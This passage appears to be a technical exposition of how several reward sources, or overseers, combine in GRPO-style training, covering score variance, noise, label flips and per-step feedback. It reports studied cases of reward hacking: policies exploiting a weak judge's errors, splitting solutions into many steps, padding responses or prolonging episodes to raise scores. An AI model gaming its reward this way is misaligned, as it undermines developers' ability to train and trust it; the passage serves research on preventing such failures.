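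The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate, while the others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the starting policy's responses correctly. But its scores for those responses had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it raised true quality significantly more slowly. After one pass through the data, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because one of only six reward models was designed to be both accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

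Each run used a single reward model, so applying this to several overseers is an inference. When an overseer whose scores vary little trains a model alone, learning is slow, but the developer can wait or take larger steps. If a second overseer with high-variance scores is training the same model, the policy moves toward that overseer's preferences in the meantime, and larger steps speed up learning from both. GRPO can speed up learning from a lone overseer, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges small differences. When two overseers' scores are summed, the one with the larger spread mostly determines that standard deviation, so the other's differences stay small.

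Razin and colleagues suggest that one advantage of using several reward models is that the combined reward is less likely to have low variance. That keeps training from stalling, but it doesn't help an overseer whose own scores hardly vary.

High variance doesn't indicate that an overseer is good either. In a second experiment, four publicly available reward models were used to train several language models. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on the RewardBench accuracy test but had the highest variance on every starting model. Training with it produced the largest increases in the reward model's own scores, but true quality did not rise correspondingly. If a reward model like this were combined at equal weight with a more accurate overseer, it would tend to have more influence on the updates.

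The variance of each reward model's scores, and which reward model worked best, also depended on the language model being trained. Effective weights measured on one language model may therefore be wrong for another.

### Measuring effective weight

The easiest way to measure each overseer's influence uses numbers that training already produces. A developer records each overseer's score for every sampled response and computes its correlation with the advantage, group by group. This correlation can mislead when overseers agree. In the example with spreads of 1 and 5, if the two overseers' scores have a correlation of +0.5, overseer A's correlation with the advantage is 0.63, mostly because A agrees with B. A's effective weight, computed from the covariance formula, is only 0.11.

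A second approach splits the gradient by overseer. Joarder and colleagues did this for their two label-free rewards, agreement among sampled answers and self-certainty. The policy loss is linear in the advantage, so it divides into one piece for each reward. Computing each piece's gradient for all the parameters would have been expensive, so they stopped at the log-probabilities of the individual pieces of text. By the chain rule, the gradient for the parameters is

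$$\nabla_\theta L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_{\ell} L,$$

where $\ell$ stands for those log-probabilities and $J$ describes how they change with the parameters. Both rewards share the same $J$, so the researchers took the ratio of the two gradients at the log-probabilities as a stand-in for the ratio at the parameters.

They found that self-certainty dominates a raw sum by using this diagnostic, which showed that its gradient was 10 to 20 times the other reward's throughout training. When they standardized each reward separately, the two gradients were similar in size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% with the raw sum and 73.0% with separate standardization. By step 280, it had fallen to 46.5% with the raw sum and 67.2% with separate standardization. Each figure comes from a single run.

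The diagnostic depends on the spreads more than it appears to. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the gradient with respect to the log-probabilities is little more than the list of advantages, repeated along each response, and its length mostly reflects the spread of each reward's scores. Even with a shared $J$, the ratio may be different for the parameters, because $J$ can stretch some directions more than others.

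Measuring the parameter gradient directly takes some care. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, point out that the squared length of a measured gradient is too large on average. If $\hat g$ is the gradient from a batch of $B$ samples and $g$ is the true one,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{B}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma),$$

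where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of a single sample's gradient, summed over all parameters. With billions of parameters, the second term can swamp the first, and an erratic overseer would appear to have a strong gradient. Their solution is to split the batch into two independent halves, compute a gradient from each and take the inner product. The errors in the halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average and leave $\|g\|^2$. To save computation, Wu and colleagues used only the parameters in the model's last attention block.

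The same trick can estimate an overseer's share of the combined gradient $g = \sum_i w_i g_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{w_i\, g_i \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}.$$

These shares sum to 1, and their signs mean the same as the signs of the effective weights computed from scores. They also account for whether the overseers push in the same direction, which comparing lengths does not.

The most direct test is to train again with one overseer removed. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Sarashina on BLEURT alone, accuracy reached 0.70. Adding readability as a second overseer, with ordinary GRPO, reduced it to 0.62, which was lower than before training. Unlike correlations or gradients, this test measures the effect on the finished model, but it requires a full training run for every overseer.

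The effect of removing an overseer can also depend on when training stops. Joarder and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with agreement alone, with self-certainty alone, and with both rewards standardized separately. The best GSM8K accuracies were similar, at 75.0%, 72.9% and 73.2%, but the runs diverged later in training. With agreement alone, accuracy dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, as the model wrote longer and longer responses that converged on the same answers. With self-certainty alone, accuracy reached zero by step 200, and the responses had shrunk to short, confident templates. With both, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200 and collapsed only after step 240. Each overseer's reward had been limiting how far the model could exploit the other's, which the best accuracies did not show.

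### Larger gradients and larger gains

A large gradient might be harmless if it came from the objective that training could improve most. Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens across tasks. They used GRPO to train two Qwen models and a Llama model on a mixture of programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, and separately on three sets of mathematics problems. They sampled every task equally often and used the same reward rule throughout: 0 for a badly formatted answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct one.

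The gradients still differed greatly. On Qwen-7B, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for mathematics, but programming had one of the smallest improvements in reward. In the mathematics-only mixture, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the other sets (so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long), even after arithmetic had almost stopped improving.

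The researchers also tried giving more training to tasks with larger gradients. If those tasks had more room to improve, this should have raised average accuracy.

| Model | Mixed tasks, equal sampling | Mixed tasks, sampling by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
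| Qwen-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

It fell in five of the six comparisons, though some of the differences are small. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to what a task can gain, not that the method is always worse. They explain that the gradient tends to shrink within one task as the model approaches the best achievable reward, but a steep objective close to its optimum can still have a larger gradient than a shallow one far from its optimum.

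The size of the advantages did not explain the differences either. Within a task, larger advantages generally went with larger gradients, but the same average advantage produced a much larger gradient on financial questions than on mathematics. So when overseers score different prompts, for example when one handles everyday requests and another handles dangerous ones, giving their scores the same spread could still leave one with a much larger gradient.

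When both overseers score the same responses, the gradient terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ are the same for both, which removes that source of imbalance. The overseers' gradients can still differ even when their scores are equally spread, because they may favour different responses and some changes in behaviour move the parameters more than others. Wu and colleagues compared tasks rather than overseers, so their experiment does not show how large this difference is.

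## Noise: what an inconsistent overseer does to itself and to the others

Some of an overseer's spread may be noise, as when overseer B, a human rater, gives the same response 6 in the morning and 9 in the afternoon. We can write each score as

$$r_B(x,y) = s_B(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

The signal $s_B$ is the average B would give the response over many scorings, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is whatever departs from it on one occasion. Noise that is unrelated to the signal adds to the variance:

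$$\sigma_B^2 = \tau_B^2 + \nu_B^2,$$

where $\tau_B$ is the spread of the signal and $\nu_B$ the spread of the noise.

A developer can estimate B's signal and noise by having B score the same responses twice. The noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance between the rounds is the variance of the signal. If B has a signal spread of 1 and a noise spread of 3, each round has a variance of 10 and the covariance is 1, which gives a correlation of 0.1.

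Scoring the same answer twice does not reveal errors that repeat. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that accepts wrong answers because they contain a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." A policy can learn to write that phrase, so a repeated error acts like signal during training. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below assume fresh noise on every scoring.

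### Noise in a raw sum

Without normalization, B's noise adds one term to the update:

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_B\,(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The noise averages zero for every response, so this term averages zero too. The expected update is the same as if B were perfectly consistent.

Each update is less reliable, though. Suppose overseer A is noise-free, also has a signal spread of 1, and holds opinions uncorrelated with B's. B's noise raises the variance of the total reward from 2 to 11, so the developer needs roughly five and a half times as many responses for an equally reliable update. This affects A as much as B. If both overseers prefer one response to another by a point, the total should favour it by two points, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 4.2. If the noise is normally distributed,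 the total ranks the pair wrongly 32% of the time.

Measures of influence based on raw scores can overstate a noisy overseer's effect on training. The covariance formula gives B an effective weight of 10/11 (0.91), although the expected update follows A and B equally. A high-variance overseer steers training only to the extent that its variance reflects consistent preferences. The rest of its variance can dominate individual updates, but those effects cancel out over time.

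### The same noise under two kinds of normalization

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a paper on training models to predict chance outcomes, points out that subtracting the group's mean leaves the advantage proportional to an unbiased estimate, but dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces a bias. The standard deviation is calculated from the same noisy scores, so a large error in one score also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. In a very large group the standard deviation approaches a fixed value, which makes the effect of noise easy to calculate.

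GRPO normally uses summed normalization, which adds the overseers' rewards and then standardizes the total. In the example, the total's standard deviation rises from $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$ to $\sqrt{1+1+9} \approx 3.32$ when B is noisy. Separate normalization standardizes each overseer's rewards before adding them, so it divides A's rewards by 1 and B's by $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.16$.

The table shows each overseer's systematic pull, meaning how much the average advantage rises when that overseer's signal rises by 1.

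| | A's pull | B's pull | Spread of noise in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, B consistent | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Summed, B noisy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Separate, B consistent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Separate, B noisy | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Under summed normalization, B's noise weakens both overseers' influence equally. GRPO's KL penalty keeps its full strength, so at that point in training the effect is like multiplying $\beta$ by 2.3. The policy stays closer to its starting point on A's objective too, even though A has not changed. Without a penalty, the weaker reward signal mainly slows learning.

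Under separate normalization, A keeps its full pull and B's falls to 0.32, the square root of the 0.1 correlation between B's two rounds of scores. B's noise still disturbs the updates, but A's signal is slightly larger than that noise, whereas without separate normalization it is a third of the noise's size. B's own signal is a third of its noise in both cases.

Separate normalization therefore equalizes the spreads of the overseers' scores but reduces the influence of the less consistent overseer. This is useful if A and B are trying to measure the same thing, but it may be harmful if only B considers, say, the risk of injury. Some risks are hard to judge, so people score them inconsistently, and those scores would then count for less however much the risks matter.

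Raising B's weight to 3.16 restores its pull to 1, but it also restores its noise to 3, as in the raw sum. Averaging repeated scores works better but requires more judgements. If B scores each response nine times independently, its noise falls from 3 to 1 and its pull under separate normalization rises to 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues, who propose normalizing each reward separately, acknowledge that equal weights can be a poor choice when reward models differ in reliability. They suggest weighting the rewards by the developer's priorities or confidence, and leave the choice of weights to future work. Priorities and confidence can conflict, since an important overseer may be unreliable.

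### A bandit with three noisy rewards

Ichihara and colleagues also compared the two kinds of normalization in a multi-armed bandit, a simple test problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among actions, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. They used 50 arms, drew each arm's average payoff $\mu_k$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let the policy sample eight arms per update for 5,000 steps. Each arm paid three rewards:

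$$R_1 = \mu_k + 10\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad R_2 = \mu_k + \varepsilon_2 - 0.1\,R_1, \qquad R_3 = \mu_k + 0.1\,\varepsilon_3,$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. (The figure captions call 10, 1 and 0.1 variances, but the text defines them as standard deviations.)

Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. The MO-GRPO paper reports that the other two methods learned $R_2$ and $R_3$ slowly or not at all, and presents this as high-variance rewards crowding out low-variance ones.

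The three rewards in this experiment barely conflict, however, because they all depend on the same arm averages. Subtracting a tenth of $R_1$ from $R_2$ lowers the expected value of $R_2$ to $0.9\mu_k$, which still ranks the arms in the same order. The best arm is therefore the same for every reward, and no policy can raise the expected value of $R_1$ at the expense of the other two. GRPO had difficulty because the noise in $R_1$ made that arm hard to find.

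The advantage of normalizing each reward separately can be calculated from the definitions. When the policy chooses arms at random, the raw sum has a signal spread of 2.9 and a noise spread of about 9.1, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.32. Standardizing each reward before summing gives spreads of 1.63 and 0.72, a ratio of about 2.3. This sevenfold improvement is enough to explain faster learning.

$R_3$ alone has a ratio of 10, so a developer who knew that the three rewards agreed would do better to discard the other two. If the rewards had favoured different arms, discarding $R_1$ would have meant ignoring whatever it measured. The bandit experiment is good evidence that separate normalization protects consistent overseers from noise, but it provides little evidence about trade-offs between overseers that want different things. The translation experiments are more informative about those trade-offs.

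### Pass-or-fail checks that make mistakes

A check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one cannot have the kind of noise described so far. An error can only lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one. If the check passes a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*,$$

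where $r^*$ is the correct score. With both error rates at 20%, the expected gap between a correct and a wrong answer falls from 1 to 0.6. The overseer loses 40% of its systematic pull even in a raw sum.

GRPO's normalization then weakens the training signal further, by an amount that depends on the prompt's difficulty. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)/\tilde\sigma$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. On a prompt the policy answers correctly half the time, noise reduces this difference from 2 to 1.2. On a prompt it answers correctly 10% of the time, the difference falls from 3.3 to 1.4, because errors on the many wrong answers increase the standard deviation.

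El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, such errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, though the policy still ends up better than the model it started from. Their formula implies that how much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. For a policy that starts at 10% accuracy and a check with both error rates at 20%, training settles at about 28% when $\beta$ is 1, compared with 45% without errors. When $\beta$ is 0.2, it settles at 99.5% instead of practically 100%.

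The researchers also developed a correction that estimates the two error rates and adjusts the update to remove the bias. Applied to existing reward models, it improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

How errors cluster can matter as much as how common they are. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models with GRPO on short Python problems, each with three unit tests. They reversed 10% of the test results during training, in four different patterns, then evaluated the models with correct results. The table gives the final validation reward, the average share of tests passed less a penalty for badly formatted answers.

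| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group of responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less damage than errors in individual responses, although most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. Reversing every result for a group turns the advantages $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

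$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A,$$

which still points the right way for any $p$ below one half.

Errors in scoring individual responses can change the ranking within a group or create differences where none exist. Suppose all eight responses in a group fail. If the overseer reverses every verdict, they all pass and the advantages remain zero. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, the group contains at least one false pass 57% of the time. With exactly one, GRPO gives that wrong response an advantage of +2.6. If a second overseer also scores the group and its scores barely differ between responses, the false pass largely determines the update.

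Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group errors on Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, the reward stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result at error rates up to 20%, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

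These results probably make noisy training look somewhat safer than it is. The errors were redrawn each time a prompt came up, and whole-group errors are the mildest kind. The researchers also added no noise to the formatting penalty, so a model could learn to produce a proper block of code even if its test results were useless. Because many early responses didn't finish within the length limit, the researchers could not separate better formatting from better programming.

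Mathematics may be a poor domain for testing how noisy rewards affect training. Plesner and colleagues left it out because earlier results conflict. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen models can improve on mathematics even with incorrect rewards, while Zhu and Kang (2026) replied that noise does hurt. If a model improves when its rewards are wrong, its improvement under noisy rewards is weak evidence that it learned from the overseer.

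A more realistic test replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy, which scored 0.487 before training, reached a best reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one passed more wrong ones. The scores it gave kept rising while the policy's true performance fell from 0.704 to 0.652, as one would expect if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's repeated errors. Plesner and colleagues caution that the curves don't prove this, and each judge had only one run.

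### Noisy labels make a reward model's scores smaller

Human inconsistency often enters before the policy's training begins, through the comparisons that train a reward model. Suppose 90% of careful judgements would favour response 1 over response 2, but 20% of the labels flip by mistake. The share of labels favouring response 1 becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the preference. A reward model that fits the noisy labels perfectly therefore has a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$ instead of $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.20$.

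| True preference | Preference in the labels | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Noise shrinks the strongest preferences most. Even unanimous judgements could produce a gap of no more than 1.39, because a fifth of the labels would point the other way. Like other differences in scale, the shrinkage does not show up in a test of ranking accuracy, but it can reverse the result when another overseer disagrees. If overseer A prefers response 2 by 1.5 points, response 1 wins the raw sum when the inconsistent overseer's gap is 2.20, but loses when noise shrinks that gap to 1.05.

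Normalization affects label noise and scoring noise differently. A trained reward model always gives the same response the same score. If label noise has only shrunk those scores, normalizing each overseer's scores separately enlarges them again and restores most of the lost influence. But normalization can't correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences from a small, noisy dataset.

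Lasting disagreement between annotators can look exactly like carelessness. If 80% of annotators favour response 1 with a probability of 90%, and the other 20% favour response 2 with the same probability, 74% of the labels will favour response 1 on average. The result would be the same if every annotator preferred response 1 but carelessly chose the other response 26% of the time. With one label per comparison, a developer cannot tell the two cases apart. Asking the same annotators again would help, since people who sincerely disagree tend to repeat their answers.

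Zeng and colleagues link the extreme scores described earlier to diverse preferences, which appears to contradict this account. Their training method, MORE, combines several preference datasets and adjusts each one's weight batch by batch, to limit how much the model learns preferences peculiar to one dataset.

One of their five datasets, about harmlessness, conflicted with the others, which may explain the result. A reward model trained on the helpfulness dataset agreed with the harmlessness labels only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and a model trained on harmlessness agreed with the helpfulness labels at the same rate. The model trained on harmlessness alone reached 67% accuracy on its own test set, but a model trained on a simple mix of all five datasets reached only 53% on that test. The mixed-data model also had smaller score gaps than one trained with MORE, while training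 on the datasets one after another produced larger gaps than MORE.

Contradictory labels partly cancelled under plain mixing, as the arithmetic predicts. The extreme scores probably come from training on labels that agree, because a wider gap between scores then always lowers the loss. This happens when a model is trained on one dataset at a time, and it could also happen in a mixture if the model can infer from the prompt which group's preferences apply. Diverse preferences would then widen the spread of scores when the model can separate them and narrow it otherwise. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

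If it is right, a single reward model trained on everyone's labels would have its smallest score gaps on the questions its annotators disagree on most. If raw scores were added together, another overseer with a firm opinion on those questions would usually prevail.

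## Frequency: how often each overseer gives feedback

An overseer with consistent, well-scaled scores can still have little influence if it gives feedback less often than the others. It may score an episode only at the end, while another overseer scores every step. It may score only some of the prompts, or supply a small share of the labels that train a shared reward model.

### Density within an episode

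An episode is one complete attempt at a task. For a chatbot it may be a single response, but an agent that edits files or searches the web can take hundreds of steps before it finishes. Suppose overseer A gives up to 0.05 points for each of 200 steps and overseer B gives up to 1 point for the finished work. A can then give up to 10 points over the episode, ten times as much as B, even though B's maximum score is twenty times A's maximum for a single step.

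Many algorithms also discount delayed rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most each overseer can offer, valued from the first step, is

$$\text{A: } \sum_{t=0}^{199} 0.05 \times 0.99^t \approx 4.33, \qquad \text{B: } 0.99^{199} \approx 0.135.$$

The ratio grows from 10:1 to about 32:1, because B's whole reward arrives at the end and A's is spread over the episode.

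The ratio also changes during the episode, because algorithms usually credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, and A has less reward left to give as the end approaches.

| Steps left | A's maximum to B's, no discount | A's maximum to B's, discount of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 : 1 | 32 : 1 |
| 100 | 5 : 1 | 8.6 : 1 |
| 20 | 1 : 1 | 1.1 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 : 1 | 0.05 : 1 |

A therefore has the most influence over how the agent starts, and B over how it finishes. B may struggle to discourage an early mistake that ruins the final result but earns good step scores.

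These figures are maximums, and only the part of the reward that the policy can change affects training. If every episode has 200 steps and A gives at least 0.045 per step whatever the agent does, 9 of A's 10 points are guaranteed and the policy can affect only the remaining point. If the agent can prolong the episode, 23 extra steps earn at least 1.035 points from A, more than B's entire reward.

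A's influence also depends on whether its step scores rise and fall together. Suppose each of the 200 scores has a standard deviation of 0.01 between episodes. Their total then has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$ if they vary independently, and $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ if they all move together. B's final check has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it passes half the episodes. Assuming that A and B are uncorrelated, A's effective weight is about 7% when its step scores vary independently and 94% when they move together. A habit that A likes, such as checking every file twice, can raise all the step scores at once, so A's influence may jump when the policy discovers such a habit.

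One way to give feedback at every step without this growth is to reward progress. If $\Phi$ measures how close the work is to completion, and each step earns the change in $\Phi$, the undiscounted total is

$$\sum_{t} \big(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = \Phi_{\text{end}} - \Phi_{\text{start}},$$

which is the same for 20 steps as for 200. Undoing a piece of work and redoing it earns nothing.

The same problem occurs at the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write and learn from. If feedback adjusts the update for every token, a long passage of reasoning receives more total adjustment than a short action, even if the action matters more. *StepOPSD* (2026) prevents this by giving every step an equal budget of adjustment and dividing it among the step's tokens.

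### When step rewards add up

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, and an outcome reward is a score for the final result. A reward model that scores steps is called a process reward model. It can speed up training by showing the policy which step went wrong. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that training with process rewards needed about 30% as many updates as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

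They got that result only after changing how the step rewards combine. Standard reinforcement learning values a step by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. The table shows one wrong solution from their training, with three steps of thinking about the problem followed by six steps of trying to solve it.

| Step | Score | Return, summed | Return, weighted toward the worst steps |
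|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The scores themselves are sensible, with negative values for the incorrect steps. But the summed returns are positive for all three thinking steps and negative for every attempt to solve the problem. The model learned from such updates to write thinking steps without ever reaching a solution.

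Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. In the exact version, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score and later steps get zero. In practice, they multiplied each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then summed as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The last column of the table shows the returns at $T = 1$. They are all negative, as they would be with an answer check, and the first incorrect step has the lowest return.

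With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the same process reward model but the minimum instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The comparison is good evidence that the collapse came from the way the scores were combined, though it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback frequency. Taking the minimum keeps returns from growing with the number of steps, but it also means good steps can't make up for bad ones.

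*PRPO* (2026) instead attributes collapses under process rewards alone to fluctuations in the rewards, which give the policy conflicting signals. It objects that taking the minimum discards most of the information in the step scores, especially the high ones. Taking the minimum also did not make the process reward model safe to use alone. In *Stop Summation*, the policy began at training step 270 to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The reward model gave these responses high scores because it scored each step without information about whether anything followed.

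### Averages and single scores

Dividing by the number of steps keeps step scores from adding up, but the policy can still change what goes into the average. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward of

$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{final verdict}.$$

A solution with three correct steps, one incorrect step and a final verdict of 0 earns $0.4 \times 3/4 = 0.30$. If the model splits each correct step into ten smaller ones, 30 of 31 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.39, although the mathematics is no better. The trained model did split simple operations into many steps, and this reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four rewards the researchers compared.

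Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, which encouraged the opposite. Unless the researchers added a penalty, the model put its entire solution into one step to collect the full score. The best reward used the step judgements only to cancel updates. Steps judged incorrect received no update when the final verdict was favourable, and neither did steps judged correct when it was unfavourable. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks to 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone, but it also needed a penalty to stop the model from adding steps. The same reward model supplied both the step judgements and the verdicts, so these experiments show more about how a policy exploits frequent feedback than about how two independent overseers compete.

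*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar failure when the outcome reward was a separate signal. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward produced long, repetitive responses, and test accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training. The paper's proposed method uses the step scores only to select training responses on which the process and outcome evaluations are consistent, and it beat outcome-only training.

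Frequent scoring can't explain every collapse, because a flawed judge of reasoning can ruin training even if it scores each response only once. *PAPO* (2026) used one score per response, for the quality of its reasoning, as the only reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, but responses then grew much longer because the scorer gave verbose answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. Frequent scoring therefore adds to the risk from a flawed judge.

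### Step feedback that fades out

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, gave an outcome overseer more protection than a raw sum would. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers over many turns of tool use. One Gemini model scored each turn. The finished work received a separate score from a program, a different Gemini model or both, depending on the task. The researchers standardized each kind of score within its group of attempts and gave turn $t$ of attempt $i$ the advantage

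$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The outcome advantage applied to every turn, so the turn scores did not outnumber it, and it had twice the nominal weight.

The turn scores still came to dominate training. After update 30, they kept rising while outcome scores fell. The table shows scores on films the model had not seen in training, along with the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

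| Training | Selecting shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| With turn scores, constant weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| With turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a constant weight, the model made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for outcome-only training. It kept gathering evidence and often stopped before delivering a result. This may be because, in the formula, a turn's process advantage depends only on that turn's score and doesn't account for using up the budget. The outcome score should be lower when the model runs out of budget, but if every attempt at a task fails to deliver anything, the outcome scores are all equal and contribute nothing to the update. Zhao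 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their solution was to keep $\lambda$ at 0.5 for 20 updates and reduce it to zero by update 30. Step feedback then helps the policy find behaviour worth rewarding early in training, while the outcome still defines success. This schedule produced the best overall score. Almost all of the improvement over outcome-only training came from the fine cut task, where attempts were longest. In the untrained model's attempts at that task, 17% of turns were good and 36% bad, whereas in shot selection 55% were good and 9% bad. An outcome score pushes every turn of an attempt in the same direction, so turn scores add more information when an attempt mixes good and bad turns.

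The schedule may not transfer easily. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the constant-weight run went wrong, and they evaluated one final model from each method four times.

Simply adding the two rewards sometimes works. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gives each step the outcome reward plus the average of several judgements of that step, and reports that the step judgements help on long tasks. Every step's reward includes the outcome, so the number of steps does not by itself favour the process overseer. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) also copies the outcome reward to every step, then centres the combined rewards to keep their sizes comparable between turns.

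*SWE-MILE* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, compares different attempts only by their outcomes. It does not standardize step scores across attempts, because the tenth step may be reading a file in one attempt and running a test in another, so their scores are not comparable. Each attempt's outcome advantage is its outcome minus the average of the others. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +1 and the rest get −1/7. The outcome advantage always stays between −1 and 1, which gives developers a fixed scale for the step credits they add to it.

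Another method keeps process bonuses from rewarding wrong answers on average. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the average process bonus among a group's incorrect solutions and subtracts it from each of their bonuses. Two wrong solutions with bonuses of 0.8 and 0.4 would end up with +0.2 and −0.2, so the better attempt is still favoured.

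### Coverage of prompts

An overseer that never scores some of the prompts has no influence on the updates from them. If overseer B scores a share $c_B$ of the prompts, its expected contribution to a raw-sum update is

$$w_B \times c_B \times (\text{average effect on the prompts it scores}).$$

Suppose overseer A scores every prompt and overseer B scores 10% of them. Their scores have the same spread and are uncorrelated. A then has ten times B's influence over training overall. Giving B a weight of 10 makes their influence equal on average, but B then affects training through occasional large updates.

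With GRPO, giving B a larger weight hardly helps. GRPO standardizes the total reward for each prompt, which limits B's influence on any one prompt. On prompts that only A scores, A's reward alone determines the advantage, so A's pull is 1. On shared prompts, A's pull is $1/\sqrt{1+w_B^2}$ and B's is $w_B/\sqrt{1+w_B^2}$. The table averages these pulls over all prompts.

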